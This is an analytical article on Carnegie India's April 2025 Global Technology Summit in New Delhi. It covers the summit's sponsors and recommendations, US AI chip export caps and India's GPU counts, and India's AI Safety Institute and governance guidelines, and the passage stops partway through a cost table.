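# Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit "Sambhavna" (New Delhi, April 2025)

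## What the summit was and how it worked

The Global Technology Summit (GTS) is an annual conference on technology and geopolitics, hosted jointly by the think tank Carnegie India and India's Ministry of External Affairs. Its ninth edition, with the theme "Sambhavna" (Hindi for "possibilities"), took place at the Oberoi hotel in New Delhi from 10 to 12 April 2025. Ministers, diplomats, company executives and researchers discussed AI, trade, space, digital public services and other subjects in public and closed-door sessions. Carnegie India then published a report with recommendations.

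The summit is separate from the intergovernmental AI summits, despite the similar names. That series began with a meeting on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, followed by summits in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in February 2025. France and India co-hosted the Paris meeting. According to Carnegie India's *2025 Global Technology Summit* (2025), it covered innovation, jobs and public-interest AI as well as safety, and ended with a statement that about 60 countries signed but the United States did not. India hosted the next one, the India AI Impact Summit, in February 2026.

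### The two hosts

Carnegie India is the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. It opened in April 2016 as the Endowment's sixth international centre, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi welcomed the plan for it, according to the Endowment's *Launch of Carnegie India* (2016). The first Global Technology Summit took place later that year.

Speeches by S. Jaishankar, the External Affairs Minister, at successive editions of the summit show most clearly why a foreign ministry should co-host a technology conference. In 2022 he asked where Indians' data resides and who processes it, and treated both as questions of geopolitics (NewsX, *Rise of India linked to rise of technology*). At the tenth edition in December 2026, he argued that technology now spreads too fast and too unevenly for any one country to shape the international order as it once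 could. According to Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026), this makes technological strength and diplomacy hard to separate. On this view, export controls, data flows and chip supply are ordinary diplomatic business. The ministry calls the GTS India's "flagship dialogue on geo-technology" (The Week, *EAM Jaishankar to address inaugural session of Global Technology Summit*, 2025). It probably also has a practical reason to work with a think tank, which can seat officials beside companies and foreign experts without committing anyone to a position.

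### The date

The summit ran from 10 to 12 April 2025, according to Carnegie India's event page. A date of December 2024 is wrong, but it may come from the page's web address, which contains "2024/12". It also fits the timing of the previous two editions. The seventh ran from 29 November to 1 December 2022, according to Carnegie India's *2022 Global Technology Summit* (2022), and the eighth from 4 to 6 December 2023, according to its *2023 Global Technology Summit* (2023), so readers would expect the ninth in late 2024.

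There was no full GTS in 2024. The archive of summit reports on Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit* page runs from 2016 to 2023 and then skips to 2025. Carnegie India instead held a smaller meeting, the first GTS Innovation Dialogue, in Bengaluru on 8 and 9 October 2024. Its *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2024* (2024) puts attendance at more than 170 people from nineteen countries. They spent most of the two days in closed workshops and roundtables on AI, digital public infrastructure (DPI) and technology partnerships. DPI means shared digital systems, such as India's Aadhaar identity scheme and UPI payments, on which governments and companies build services. The hosts chose a city outside Delhi to reach engineers, start-ups and investors, and to discuss the technical side of policy in more depth.

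The GTS has since returned to its old time of year. The tenth edition ran from 2 to 4 December 2026 with the theme "Pravaah", or flow, and a programme of ten closed sessions and more than 25 public ones, as announced in IANS's *India to host 10th edition of Global Technology Summit from Dec 2* (2026).

### From closed rooms to published recommendations

The fullest account of the summit is *Report 2025* (2025), by its organiser, Carnegie India. The proceedings began on 9 April 2025, a day before the official opening, with a closed forum for officials, think tanks and companies from India, Europe and the United States. Carnegie India held it with the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, opened the forum and is the only speaker there whom Carnegie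 India names.

Eight more closed discussions followed, five on 10 April, two on 11 April and one on 12 April. Two were Track 1.5 dialogues, in which officials talk with company representatives and outside experts. The public programme ran on 11 and 12 April, so the "inaugural" address came on the second day. The printed agenda has 26 public items, excluding welcomes and closing remarks. IANS's *Global Technology Summit* (2025), an advance notice, had announced more than 40.

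The Policy Pathways section of the report published after the summit groups recommendations by theme, usually three to each, on subjects ranging from an AI safety institute (a state-backed body that tests AI models) to drug supply chains. Carnegie India writes that these "emerged from the discussions" and that it printed the most significant. The report describes no vote, drafting group or sign-off by participants, and it records no dissent from any recommendation. It is also unclear whose recommendations they are, because Carnegie's standard notice, which appears on its page for the 2023 edition, for example, says that it takes no institutional positions on public policy. They are best read as the organiser's summary of what participants favoured.

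Three sets of recommendations also seem to be under the wrong headings, so they need some care when quoted. Advice from the panel on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheaply built AI model had attracted wide attention a few months earlier, appears under "Safeguarding Cybersecurity of Critical Infrastructure". The advice on critical infrastructure, including a proposal for an Indian cyber command, appears under the DeepSeek heading. The third set, on international norms for cybersecurity, appears under "Future of DPI". The session summaries later in the same report show which topic each set belongs to.

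Outsiders can check the public sessions more easily than the eight closed discussions. For the public sessions, Carnegie India has posted the agenda with named speakers and a link to recordings. The printed summaries mostly attribute views to "panelists" in general, so the recordings are the only way to learn who held which view. No recording is available for the closed discussions. Carnegie India summarises each one in a paragraph without naming any participants, so readers cannot tell whether a recommendation had the support of the whole room or of only two people.

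Carnegie India counts more than 1,100 news articles about the summit, but the coverage is less useful than that number suggests. Much of the detailed reporting on the opening session is the same text from the news agency ANI, published by different outlets, and ANI was one of the summit's media and digital partners.

### Scale, money and speakers

Carnegie India reports 98 speakers, more than 180 participants in the closed sessions and 2,002 people attending in person, the most for any edition up to then. These are the organiser's figures, though the number of speakers can be compared with the agenda. The online figures are less reliable, because Carnegie India puts total video views at about 2.7 million on one page and total viewership at more than 8 million on the next, without explaining the difference.

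The philanthropic funder was Tata Trusts, an Indian charitable group. Eleven companies supported the event as "summit partners": the American technology firms Amazon, Google, IBM, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm and Salesforce, the payments company Mastercard, Germany's SAP and India's Tata Consultancy Services. The "knowledge partners" included the Gates Foundation, the German Marshall Fund, the EkStep Foundation and the United Nations' disarmament office. The report does not list how much each organization paid.

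Every summit partner except Qualcomm had at least one employee on the public agenda, sixteen people in all. Four of the seven speakers on the panel "The Promise of Artificial Intelligence" came from summit partners.

Companies that help pay for a policy conference may also influence its recommendations. One of the Policy Pathways, for example, favours promoting American open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) and keeping them free of export controls. Meta, which publishes Llama, the best-known American family of such models, helped fund the summit and supplied speakers. Nothing in the report shows that Meta pressed for this recommendation, and others had their own reasons to want it. But the recommendation came out of a closed session, so outsiders cannot rule out Meta's influence.

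There is still a serious case for including the companies. They build the models and run the data centres, so they are the first to know much of what governments want to know about cost, supply and security. Speakers at the summit also made this case. A panel on the geopolitics of technology held that national security now depends on private firms, and one on cybersecurity wanted companies to help write international norms because they have the most experience of using AI in defence. Both panels included summit partners, though that does not make the argument wrong. The audience at a public session can see who employs each speaker and allow for that. This is harder with closed sessions, one of which produced the most specific advice on AI, including changes to the AI Diffusion Rule, a US limit on exports of advanced chips.

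New Kerala's *Geared up for a high degree of urgency, Jaishankar on US* reported that Jaishankar told the audience the optimistic theme was entirely the organisers' choice, but that it matched the outlook of the government, which co-hosted the summit.

### Jaishankar's opening

Jaishankar's address on 11 April and his subsequent conversation with Carnegie India's director, Rudra Chaudhuri, shaped much of the event. The United States had just announced tariffs on more than 180 countries and then paused most of them. Jaishankar began with a joke about the two "T" words, technology and tariffs, and asked the audience to think about how they were connected. Business Today's *Jaishankar At Global Tech Summit* (2025) includes video of the address.

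Jaishankar began with the United States, which he said had "fundamentally changed its approach to engaging the world". Iyer (2025) reported in *Jaishankar highlights US-China shifts at Carnegie Summit* that Jaishankar saw technology as a large part of President Trump's programme of making America great again, a link he thought had been much less clear between 2016 and 2020. The second shift was China's rise, which had been gradual, with a few dramatic moments such as DeepSeek. He judged it as consequential as the American shift and partly a cause of it. In his account, Europe had lost out. Five years earlier it had balanced its relations with the United States, Russia and China better than anyone, but now all three relationships were under strain.

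In the conversation, he said that governments could once treat some sectors as harmless commerce, but the list of sensitive sectors has grown until "Nothing is only trade anymore". Punjab Kesari's *External Affairs Minister talks trade and tech at Carnegie Summit* (2025) also reports his remark that relations between the United States and China pose a "Goldilocks problem". Deep collaboration between them could disadvantage India, and the opposite extreme would not suit India either. He added that the two powers would not arrange a happy medium for everyone else's benefit.

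Jaishankar thought India could skip stages that richer countries had gone through, and that its many skilled people and large datasets suited it to a world that prizes both. He left open how India would profit from the data, asking who the consumers are, where the refineries are, and what the trade will look like if data is the new oil. He said India was ready to move fast on a trade deal with Washington, and that it would have to amend its nuclear liability law to reassure foreign suppliers if it was to reach 100 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2047.

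StratNews Global's *Two Ts, One Planet* (2025) is a livelier account of the session, but it is not a safe source for quotations. It attributes speeches in Paris and Munich to Vice President Harris that her successor, JD Vance, gave, and it includes a quip about source code and surveillance that is not in the agency reports.

### The programme

All three official days included sessions on AI. The session titles in the table come from the agenda. The table includes two sessions on India–US technology ties because they covered AI chips and models, among other subjects. TRUST is the India–US technology initiative launched earlier in 2025.

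| Session | Date (April 2025) | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Track 1.5 on U.S.–India Roadmap on Accelerating AI Infrastructure | 10 | Closed |
| India's AI Summit: From Action to Impact | 10 | Closed |
| AI: A Reality Check (keynote, then a conversation) | 11 | Open |
| Demystifying DeepSeek: The Future of AI | 11 | Open |
| U.S.–India Technology Cooperation: Take Stock | 11 | Open |
| TRUST: A New Playbook for U.S.–India Strategic Technology Cooperation | 11 | Open |
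| Video message from the UN technology envoy | 11 | Open |
| The Promise of Artificial Intelligence | 11 | Open |
| AI & Cybersecurity: Opportunities and Risks | 11 | Open |
| Unlocking Agritech for the Global South | 12 | Closed |
| Keynote address by S. Krishnan, India's IT ministry | 12 | Open |
| India's AI Summit: The Road Ahead | 12 | Open |
| Powering AI: Sustainable Futures | 12 | Open |

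In the rest of the programme, Piyush Goyal, the commerce minister, discussed trade with the European Union and the United States, and a panel called "'Tariffied' World" dealt with the new American tariffs. Another panel covered rules for conduct in space, where treaties have not kept up with the growth in commercial satellites and debris. A closed workshop and several public sessions covered digital public infrastructure. Officials from Uganda, Nigeria, Malawi and the Dominican Republic described their systems, and a speaker from Morocco said 22 million people were enrolled in its digital identity scheme. The second Track 1.5 dialogue was about medicines, particularly how India and the United States could rely less on China for active ingredients. At a closed session on civil nuclear power, participants identified India's 2010 liability law as the main obstacle to new projects. They also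 saw small reactors as one way to supply the electricity that AI data centres need.

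## Computing power and US export rules

The summit opened on 10 April 2025, five weeks before exporters had to comply with a US regulation limiting how many advanced AI chips India could buy. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which supply most of the computing power, or compute, that companies need to train and run AI models. American firms design the best of them, so the US government has some control over who gets them. Participants discussed the limit in both open and closed sessions.

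### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, published the full text as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. Buyers based in eighteen allied countries and territories, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, generally needed no licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. China and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed under the strict controls they already faced. For all other countries, exporters could expect a licence only until the country reached a fixed cap.

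India was in this capped group, often called "tier two". The group included the vast majority of countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) noted that they ranged from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia. All had the same basic cap, regardless of population.

The bureau set the cap at 790,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP) for 2025 to 2027 combined. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip at the time, does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The cap therefore equals about 50,000 H100s, the same figure as in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A faster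 chip has a higher TPP, so a country buying newer models would reach the cap with fewer of them.

| Limit in the rule | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt purchases, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–27 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country cap after an agreement with Washington | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One nationally validated company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
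| One nationally validated company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Under the rule, India could have received more chips than its national cap of 50,000, as the last two rows of the table show. A company that passed a US security review became a "validated end user" with its own allowance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirmed that a validated company's chips would not count against the national cap. An Indian data-centre company could apply for this status. American cloud companies could apply for a worldwide version, which let them place up to 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in India, more than the national cap. But applicants had to complete an intensive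 application and meet strict security requirements, and the US government decided whether to approve them.

### India's 15,000 GPUs against the cap

In his keynote on 12 April, S. Krishnan, secretary (the top civil servant) of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, reported that the IndiaAI Mission had deployed 15,000 GPUs. The mission is the government's programme to fund compute, datasets and models. If all the GPUs were H100s, their combined total processing performance (TPP) would be 237,000,000, or 30 per cent of India's cap.

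The share of the cap used depends heavily on the type of chip. Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* described the H100s on offer as widely used. H200s would use the same share as H100s, since the Institute for Progress describes the H200 as an H100 with more memory. Weaker chips would use less, and some, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count towards the cap. The newest chips would use much more. An industry executive at the summit put the cap at about 17,000 of them, in which case 15,000 would have used 88 per cent of it.

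The 30 per cent figure is right only if every chip arrived under a licence after the rule took effect in January 2025. The bureau did not count earlier imports towards the cap, and it exempted small purchases. Each buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year under that exemption, so nine buyers could in principle have brought in all 15,000 without using any of the cap. Private providers supply the mission's GPUs, which start-ups and universities rent at subsidised rates. Storyboard18 counted fourteen such providers later in 2025.

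For H100s, the true share was between zero and 30 per cent. The government's own pool was not about to exhaust the cap in April 2025, and private data centres and later growth were the larger worry.

### The closed dialogue on AI infrastructure

On 10 April Carnegie India held a closed Track 1.5 dialogue on this subject. Its agenda came from a joint statement that Prime Minister Modi and President Trump had issued at the White House on 13 February. In it, the two leaders launched the TRUST initiative (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology) and promised a "U.S.-India Roadmap on Accelerating AI Infrastructure". The roadmap was meant to get more American AI infrastructure built in India, remove obstacles to financing, powering and connecting it, and support new AI models and applications.

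*The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) is the most detailed account and contains much more than the summary in the summit report. Both writers worked for Carnegie India, so it is still the organiser's version.

Participants wanted Washington to revise the rule. They proposed setting each country's cap by its population, its use of AI and its "friendliness" to the United States. They also wanted simpler paperwork, arguing that most of the companies concerned already had safeguards against smuggling. An executive from an American semiconductor firm, whom Chaudhuri and Mohanty do not name, warned that India would soon exceed its cap because demand was growing for newer chips to run large AI services. The executive also said the 7 per cent ceiling could affect the investment plans of American cloud companies that already had a large presence in India. A chip firm has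 an interest in looser caps. The warning also combines two separate limits, since a cloud company subject to the 7 per cent ceiling would not have been using up India's national cap.

The second recommendation was reliable power for data centres. Participants complained of poor distribution, too little diversity of supply and caps on the use of green energy. They suggested special zones with stable transmission, geothermal energy, American natural gas and more domestic production of transformers, which were in short supply. Some favoured small nuclear reactors, but Chaudhuri and Mohanty judged these unfeasible in the near term because they are expensive and take six or seven years to build. Participants in the summit's separate session on nuclear power called them critical to India's AI goals. Reactors may prove critical later, but they could not have relieved a shortage in 2025 or 2026.

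The third was to promote American open-weight models and keep them free of export controls. Many Indian developers build on such models by adding their own data. Participants thought a joint statement from the two governments would reassure these developers and steer them away from models the participants considered untrusted. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lent some support to this concern, arguing that chip limits gave tier-two countries a motive to turn to open-source AI, to which China was the most prolific contributor.

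But the rule exempted open-weight models because the bureau judged that their benefits outweighed their risks "for now". Participants were asking Washington to promise that the exemption would last. Meta, which helped fund the summit and publishes the open-weight Llama models, stood to gain from such a promise. Its vice president for policy, Rob Sherman, spoke on the TRUST panel the next day.

Carnegie India left some of the meeting's advice out of its short list. Companies objected to draft Indian rules that would require them to keep some data in the country. Participants suggested certifying AI systems as fair or fit for a particular use instead of making developers disclose their training data. They also wanted a single office to handle data centre approvals, and more financing for data centres from American agencies and Indian public banks.

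### Was India the target?

Tarun Chhabra, the White House National Security Council's coordinator for technology under Biden, gave a different view of the rule in an open session on 11 April. Carnegie India (2025) attributes the remarks only to "the speaker", but Carnegie India's agenda shows that he was Chhabra. It lists his former post and no current employer.

Chhabra said the rule was mainly meant to stop China from getting advanced computing through third countries and to deal with subsidised AI infrastructure in the Gulf, not to hold back India. The rule's text supports him on China, since the bureau cited reports of Chinese companies using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. The White House fact sheet names neither India nor any Gulf state, though it warns against moving critical technology offshore.

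His account of the rule's purpose is consistent with the closed dialogue's complaints about its effect on India, since a uniform cap could restrict a country that nobody intended to target. Chaudhuri and Mohanty themselves called the rationale sound, and their proposal to vary caps by population and friendliness would have kept the controls while loosening them for India.

Chhabra's explanation, at least as Carnegie India summarises it, leaves out another aim of the rule, which was to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and allied countries. The bureau wrote that buyers under the country caps could develop "any AI models short of the frontier". It set the allowances for validated companies about a year behind the computing clusters it thought the most advanced models would need. Indian companies wanting to train frontier models would have faced this restriction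 even if no chips had been smuggled to China.

Chhabra also recommended open-weight models such as Llama as an alternative to DeepSeek and said there were no current plans for export controls. He had left government by then, so this was his informed opinion and did not commit the Trump administration.

### TRUST, DeepSeek and energy

The panel on TRUST had speakers from MeitY, Meta, the American chip industry's trade association and the Indian drug company Biocon. They treated the American chipmaker Micron's facility in Gujarat as an early success but wanted more AI computing infrastructure around it. They also asked that AI cooperation remain "a two-way exchange", which in practice meant settling India's concerns about export controls.

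TRUST succeeded the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), which Biden and Modi announced in May 2022. Carnegie India's report wrongly dates iCET to 2021. ORF America's *Why Technology Alliances Matter* gives the correct year and describes TRUST as iCET under a new name, with a sharper focus on AI.

The panel on DeepSeek discussed whether India needed so much compute. The organisers' introduction said the Chinese company had matched leading models "at a fraction of the cost", reportedly with fewer and less advanced chips. Panellists thought DeepSeek's success showed that countries with limited budgets could build competitive AI, and said it had been welcomed in Africa.

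DeepSeek's often-cited figure of about $5.6 million for its V3 model covers the final training run but not earlier research and experiments. The run used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have about the same TPP as H100s but slower connections between chips. In September 2025 the company reported that turning V3 into its better-known R1 model had cost another $294,000. These low figures are for single runs and do not represent the cost of building an AI company. That many H800s would have taken up about 4 per cent of India's cap, so the cap alone would not have prevented an Indian company from doing a similar run.

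Even so, the panel's recommendations include more domestic compute and long-term backing for promising start-ups, on the model of China's "national champions". If a competitive model needs thousands of chips rather than hundreds of thousands, a country with India's budget has more reason to buy them. Models also need computing power after training, each time they answer a user. Nandan Nilekani, the co-founder of Infosys, said in his keynote that AI would succeed in India only if each use of a model, known as an inference, cost about one rupee. Cheaper models help with that, but serving hundreds of millions of people would still require a great deal of hardware.

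Panellists wanted India to pursue applications with a measurable effect rather than high benchmark scores. They also wanted more money for the national AI programme and less bureaucracy.

Unlike the closed dialogue, which looked for more electricity, the panel on AI's energy use focused on reducing demand. Speakers from Salesforce, SAP, the Indian software company Vigyanlabs and the foreign ministry expected AI's energy demand to rise significantly by 2030. They suggested measuring models by their efficiency and building small data centres that run on solar power and need no water. They argued that efficient models would also save companies money. Efficient models do lower the cost of each task, but total energy demand can still rise if cheaper AI leads people to use much more of it. Carnegie India's summary gives no figures for how far these measures could offset the growth.

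### What happened to the three recommendations

The US government dropped the rule within weeks. On 8 May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* reported that the administration intended to replace it with something simpler. Later that month the bureau announced it would rescind the rule, told its staff not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. In December 2025 Chaudhuri said the administration was still considering a new framework, according to LatestLY's *India's Approach to AI Rooted in Public Benefit Rather Than Fear-Driven Regulation*.

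Other controls continued, though Washington relaxed some, even for China. In January 2026 it allowed certain H200 sales there. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, estimated that China could buy up to 850,000 H200s under the new threshold, seventeen times as many as the old rule's basic cap would have allowed India.

The participants in New Delhi had asked for the rule to be revised, so its withdrawal gave India more than they had sought. There is no direct evidence that the participants influenced the decision. American officials attended the summit and could have reported the request to their government, but the new administration had its own reasons to drop a complicated Biden policy that affected most of the world.

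The power problem remained in early 2026. At an event recorded in the Stimson Center's *Democratizing AI* (2026), the researcher Jibu Elias called infrastructure, including electricity and land, the biggest constraint on US–India cooperation. Anand Raghuraman of Mastercard was more positive, saying that TRUST had protected AI cooperation from the two countries' trade disputes and made the rules clearer to companies. He added that decisions in Washington would continue to affect India's access to compute.

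Open-weight models were already free of export controls before the summit, so the third recommendation changed little on that point. Nine months after participants in New Delhi proposed a joint statement, those at the Stimson event were still discussing how the two governments might work together on open-source AI.

Private investment grew faster than this might suggest. Dhruva Jaishankar (not the minister) and Bean reported in *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation* that Google had broken ground on a $15 billion AI centre in Visakhapatnam and that Microsoft was investing $17.5 billion in India over four years. Raghuraman credited such investments largely to India's size, talent and demand, and saw TRUST as a further signal that the two countries would remain open to each other.

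India's public pool of GPUs grew quickly. Soon after the summit, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw put the total at 18,000, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission to Procure 14,000 More GPUs to Fast-Track Indigenous AI Infrastructure* (2025). ETV Bharat's *IndiaAI Mission Expands Compute Power, Foundation Model Development* (2025) reported that it had reached 34,333 by 30 May 2025. These totals cover GPUs that approved providers had offered to the IndiaAI Mission, so the number in daily use may have been lower. In February 2026 Vaishnaw announced that 20,000 more would be added to the existing 38,000, according to Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026).

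If all 58,000 GPUs were H100s and all counted towards the old cap, they would exceed it by 16 per cent, even without chips in private data centres. The mission's chief executive expects India to need more than 100,000, according to *India AI Mission CEO highlights plans to scale GPU capacity beyond 100,000*. The semiconductor executive's warning in April 2025 was therefore reasonable, even if small purchases and validated companies would have let India import some chips beyond the cap.

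### Export controls at the tenth summit

By the tenth Global Technology Summit, in December 2026, the discussion had moved from one American rule to dependence on foreign technology in general. Minister Jaishankar said that AI would reshape the global order and that India needed its own capabilities and trusted partners, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026).

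A panel on digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on, discussed the same problem. Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate* (2026) has the fullest account. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the AI company Anthropic, a former president of the Carnegie Endowment, defended export controls in some cases. He said democracies should stay at the frontier of AI, and that a model able to find flaws in software could also help people exploit them. But he thought India should have a part in the debate, and that the United States and China should not settle it between themselves.

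The other speakers cared more about keeping India's options open. Kishore Balaji of IBM doubted that India could or should build every layer of its technology itself. Ashish Arora, who runs the data-centre company Nxtra, expected much of India's new capacity to serve foreign customers. He thought the country would therefore have to stay open to foreign technology, with tighter controls for defence and banking. Linda Griffin of Mozilla wanted governments to consider what it would cost to change suppliers, and argued that open systems make governments less dependent on any one company.

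## AI safety institutes and the rules for AI

The summit's published agenda has no session on AI safety institutes and lists no speaker as representing one. Carnegie India mentions the subject once in its report, in the last of three recommendations about the India AI Impact Summit. It advises India to lead a Global South-centred model of AI governance by learning from earlier AI summits, advancing voluntary company commitments, and "setting up an AI Safety Institute rooted in democratic values". The Indian government had announced an AI safety institute ten weeks before the summit.

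### Where the recommendation came from

Three sessions dealt with the India AI Impact Summit: a closed brainstorming session on 10 April, and S. Krishnan's keynote and an open panel on 12 April. The recommendation most likely came from the closed session. Its participants agreed that India could craft a "socio-technical governance model rooted in democratic values", which is close to the recommendation's wording, and they wanted continuity with commitments from previous summits. But Carnegie India's summary of the session does not mention an institute.

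Its summaries of the keynote and the open panel don't either, although the panellists drew lessons from Britain, South Korea and France and called for stronger state capacity and "institutional frameworks". Someone may have proposed an institute in any of the three sessions, or Carnegie India's staff, who had been writing about the idea for almost a year, may have added it when they summarised the discussions.

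### What India had already announced

Britain set up the first AI safety institute after the Bletchley Park summit of 2023, and several other governments followed. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) explained how the institutes differed. The American institute belonged to a standards agency and Singapore's to a university. The EU's AI Office could enforce the law, while the British institute had no regulatory powers but had already tested five AI models. In May 2024 ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in a network. India was not part of that agreement, though it joined a broader ministerial statement in Seoul.

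By December 2024 the Indian government had consulted companies, academics, civil society and international bodies on the scope and operating model of an AI safety institute, according to a written answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament. On 8 January 2025 the IndiaAI Mission signed an agreement with Microsoft that included help setting up the institute, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI and Microsoft join hands to harness Artificial Intelligence's potential* (2025). Microsoft was later one of the summit's partners.

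IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January. The Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke design, in which a centre within the IndiaAI Mission works with universities, research bodies and companies that take on individual projects. The institute's research was to use Indian datasets and suit India's languages and social conditions.

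The mission had already chosen eight projects. A team at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur was to study machine unlearning, or removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Another team, in Raipur, was to work on bias, and Civic Data Labs was building a tool for auditing algorithms. The remaining five projects covered privacy, synthetic data, explanations of AI decisions, ethical certification and governance testing. A second call invited proposals on watermarking, deepfake detection, ethical frameworks, risk assessment and stress testing. Most of this work concerns whether AI systems treat people fairly and handle their data properly. Stress testing could include checking whether a model can do something dangerous, but the announcement did not specify that.

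Abhishek Singh, chief executive of IndiaAI and the official best placed to discuss the institute, spoke on the summit panel "The Promise of Artificial Intelligence". The agenda lists only his ministry post.

### What the recommendation added

In April 2025, "setting up" an institute could still have meant turning an announced institute into a working one. That would have required India to decide on staff, funding and access to companies' models, and Carnegie India made no recommendations on any of these. It also did not define "democratic values", which may have been a promise of public scrutiny or a way to distinguish an Indian institute from a Chinese one.

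The recommendation did give the institute an international purpose, whereas the January announcement had focused on Indian conditions. Carnegie India had raised even this idea before. In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, its director, Chaudhuri (2024), reported that supporters wanted an Indian institute to inspire other countries in the Global South and stop richer states from writing the norms alone. Sceptics in industry and government feared another bureaucracy, and some asked whether India was considering an institute only because the West wanted one.

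Chaudhuri proposed keeping the institute away from regulation. He suggested basing it at a leading technology university or an incubator for social projects, and thought it need not be called an institute. Engineers from Kenya, Nauru, Germany or the United States could work there on uses of AI in farming, water or health, with low-cost computing power and open-source models adapted to local data. This might have reassured the sceptics, but it describes an innovation laboratory more than a testing body. Mohanty and Bharadwaj had put more weight on testing, and expected companies to support it because national expertise could help "counteract burdensome regulation".

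The government's design resembles Chaudhuri's in its academic partners and links to industry. That does not show that he influenced it, since officials had consulted widely and Singapore already had a university-based institute. His September 2024 essay did, however, contain much more that officials could use than the summit's single line.

### The institute and the guidelines since the summit

The institute's role became clearer on 5 November 2025, when the government released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) from MeitY, the electronics and IT ministry. At the launch, the government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, summed up the guidelines as "Do No Harm", according to News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

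The drafting committee judged that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", because existing laws on data, consumer protection and crime covered many of the risks. It preferred voluntary measures, some of which regulators could later make compulsory. One of its seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", is that responsible innovation should come before caution, other things being equal. The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which organisations could report harm without fear of penalties. It proposed that a company's liability should depend on its role, the level of risk and the care it took.

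Under this scheme, the safety institute advises and sector regulators enforce the rules. The committee wanted the institute to test AI systems, draft standards, study emerging risks, train officials and represent India in the international network. It would also support a new AI Governance Group that coordinates ministries and a new expert committee that advises the group. The guidelines describe the institute as "recently established" and recommend that the government give it adequate resources.

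Four of the eleven people listed on the committee had been on the summit's programme: Abhishek Singh, Debjani Ghosh of the government think tank NITI Aayog, the lawyer Rahul Matthan and Amlan Mohanty. Mohanty had co-written the 2024 essay calling for an institute and moderated "The Promise of Artificial Intelligence". If Carnegie India influenced the institute's role, it more plausibly did so through people like him than through the recommendation. But the government had published a draft of the guidelines in January 2025, before the summit, and received more than 2,500 comments on it.

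There is less to report about what the safety institute has done. The IndiaAI Mission and the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras held a meeting on safe and trusted AI in December 2025. NeGD's announcement, *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave*, did not name the safety institute.

In February 2026, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) listed the institute among the bodies that the guidelines recommended establishing and repeated the call for adequate resources. A month later, the government's magazine, *New India Samachar* (2026), described the institute as working on tools and frameworks through the hub-and-spoke model. These accounts show that India was funding safety research, but they do not describe a test of any named model or cover the institute's work after March 2026.

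### Nilekani's "reality check"

The summit's own discussion of AI risk began with Nandan Nilekani of Infosys, who had led the creation of Aadhaar. In his keynote, "AI: A Reality Check", he accepted that there was hype around AI but focused on why it would be hard to use at scale. He argued that society now intends to let AI make decisions that people used to make, rather than just carry out instructions as earlier technologies did, so its errors attract closer scrutiny, which slows adoption.

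Carnegie India's summary does not explain why people should judge a machine more harshly than a person who makes the same mistake. One plausible reason is that a clerk who misreads a form harms one applicant, while a model with the same fault may repeat it in every similar case. It can also be harder to hold someone responsible for a model's error.

Nilekani distinguished between companies, which need accuracy because mistakes damage their brands, and governments, which have to keep the public's trust while working with rigid structures and data that departments hold separately. He recommended narrow uses that improve people's skills, and expected most Indians to access AI by speaking to a mobile phone. He thought Aadhaar and the UPI payment system gave India a head start because new services could build on them.

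Nilekani's target of "one rupee per inference" (a little over one US cent for each use of a model) can be used to estimate the cost of wide adoption. The table shows the cost at that price for three levels of use and compares it with the IndiaAI Mission's total budget of ₹103.72 billion, which the government approved in March 2024.

| People using AI | Inferences per person per day | Cost per year | Share of the mission's total budget |
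|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | ₹3.65 billion | 3.5% |
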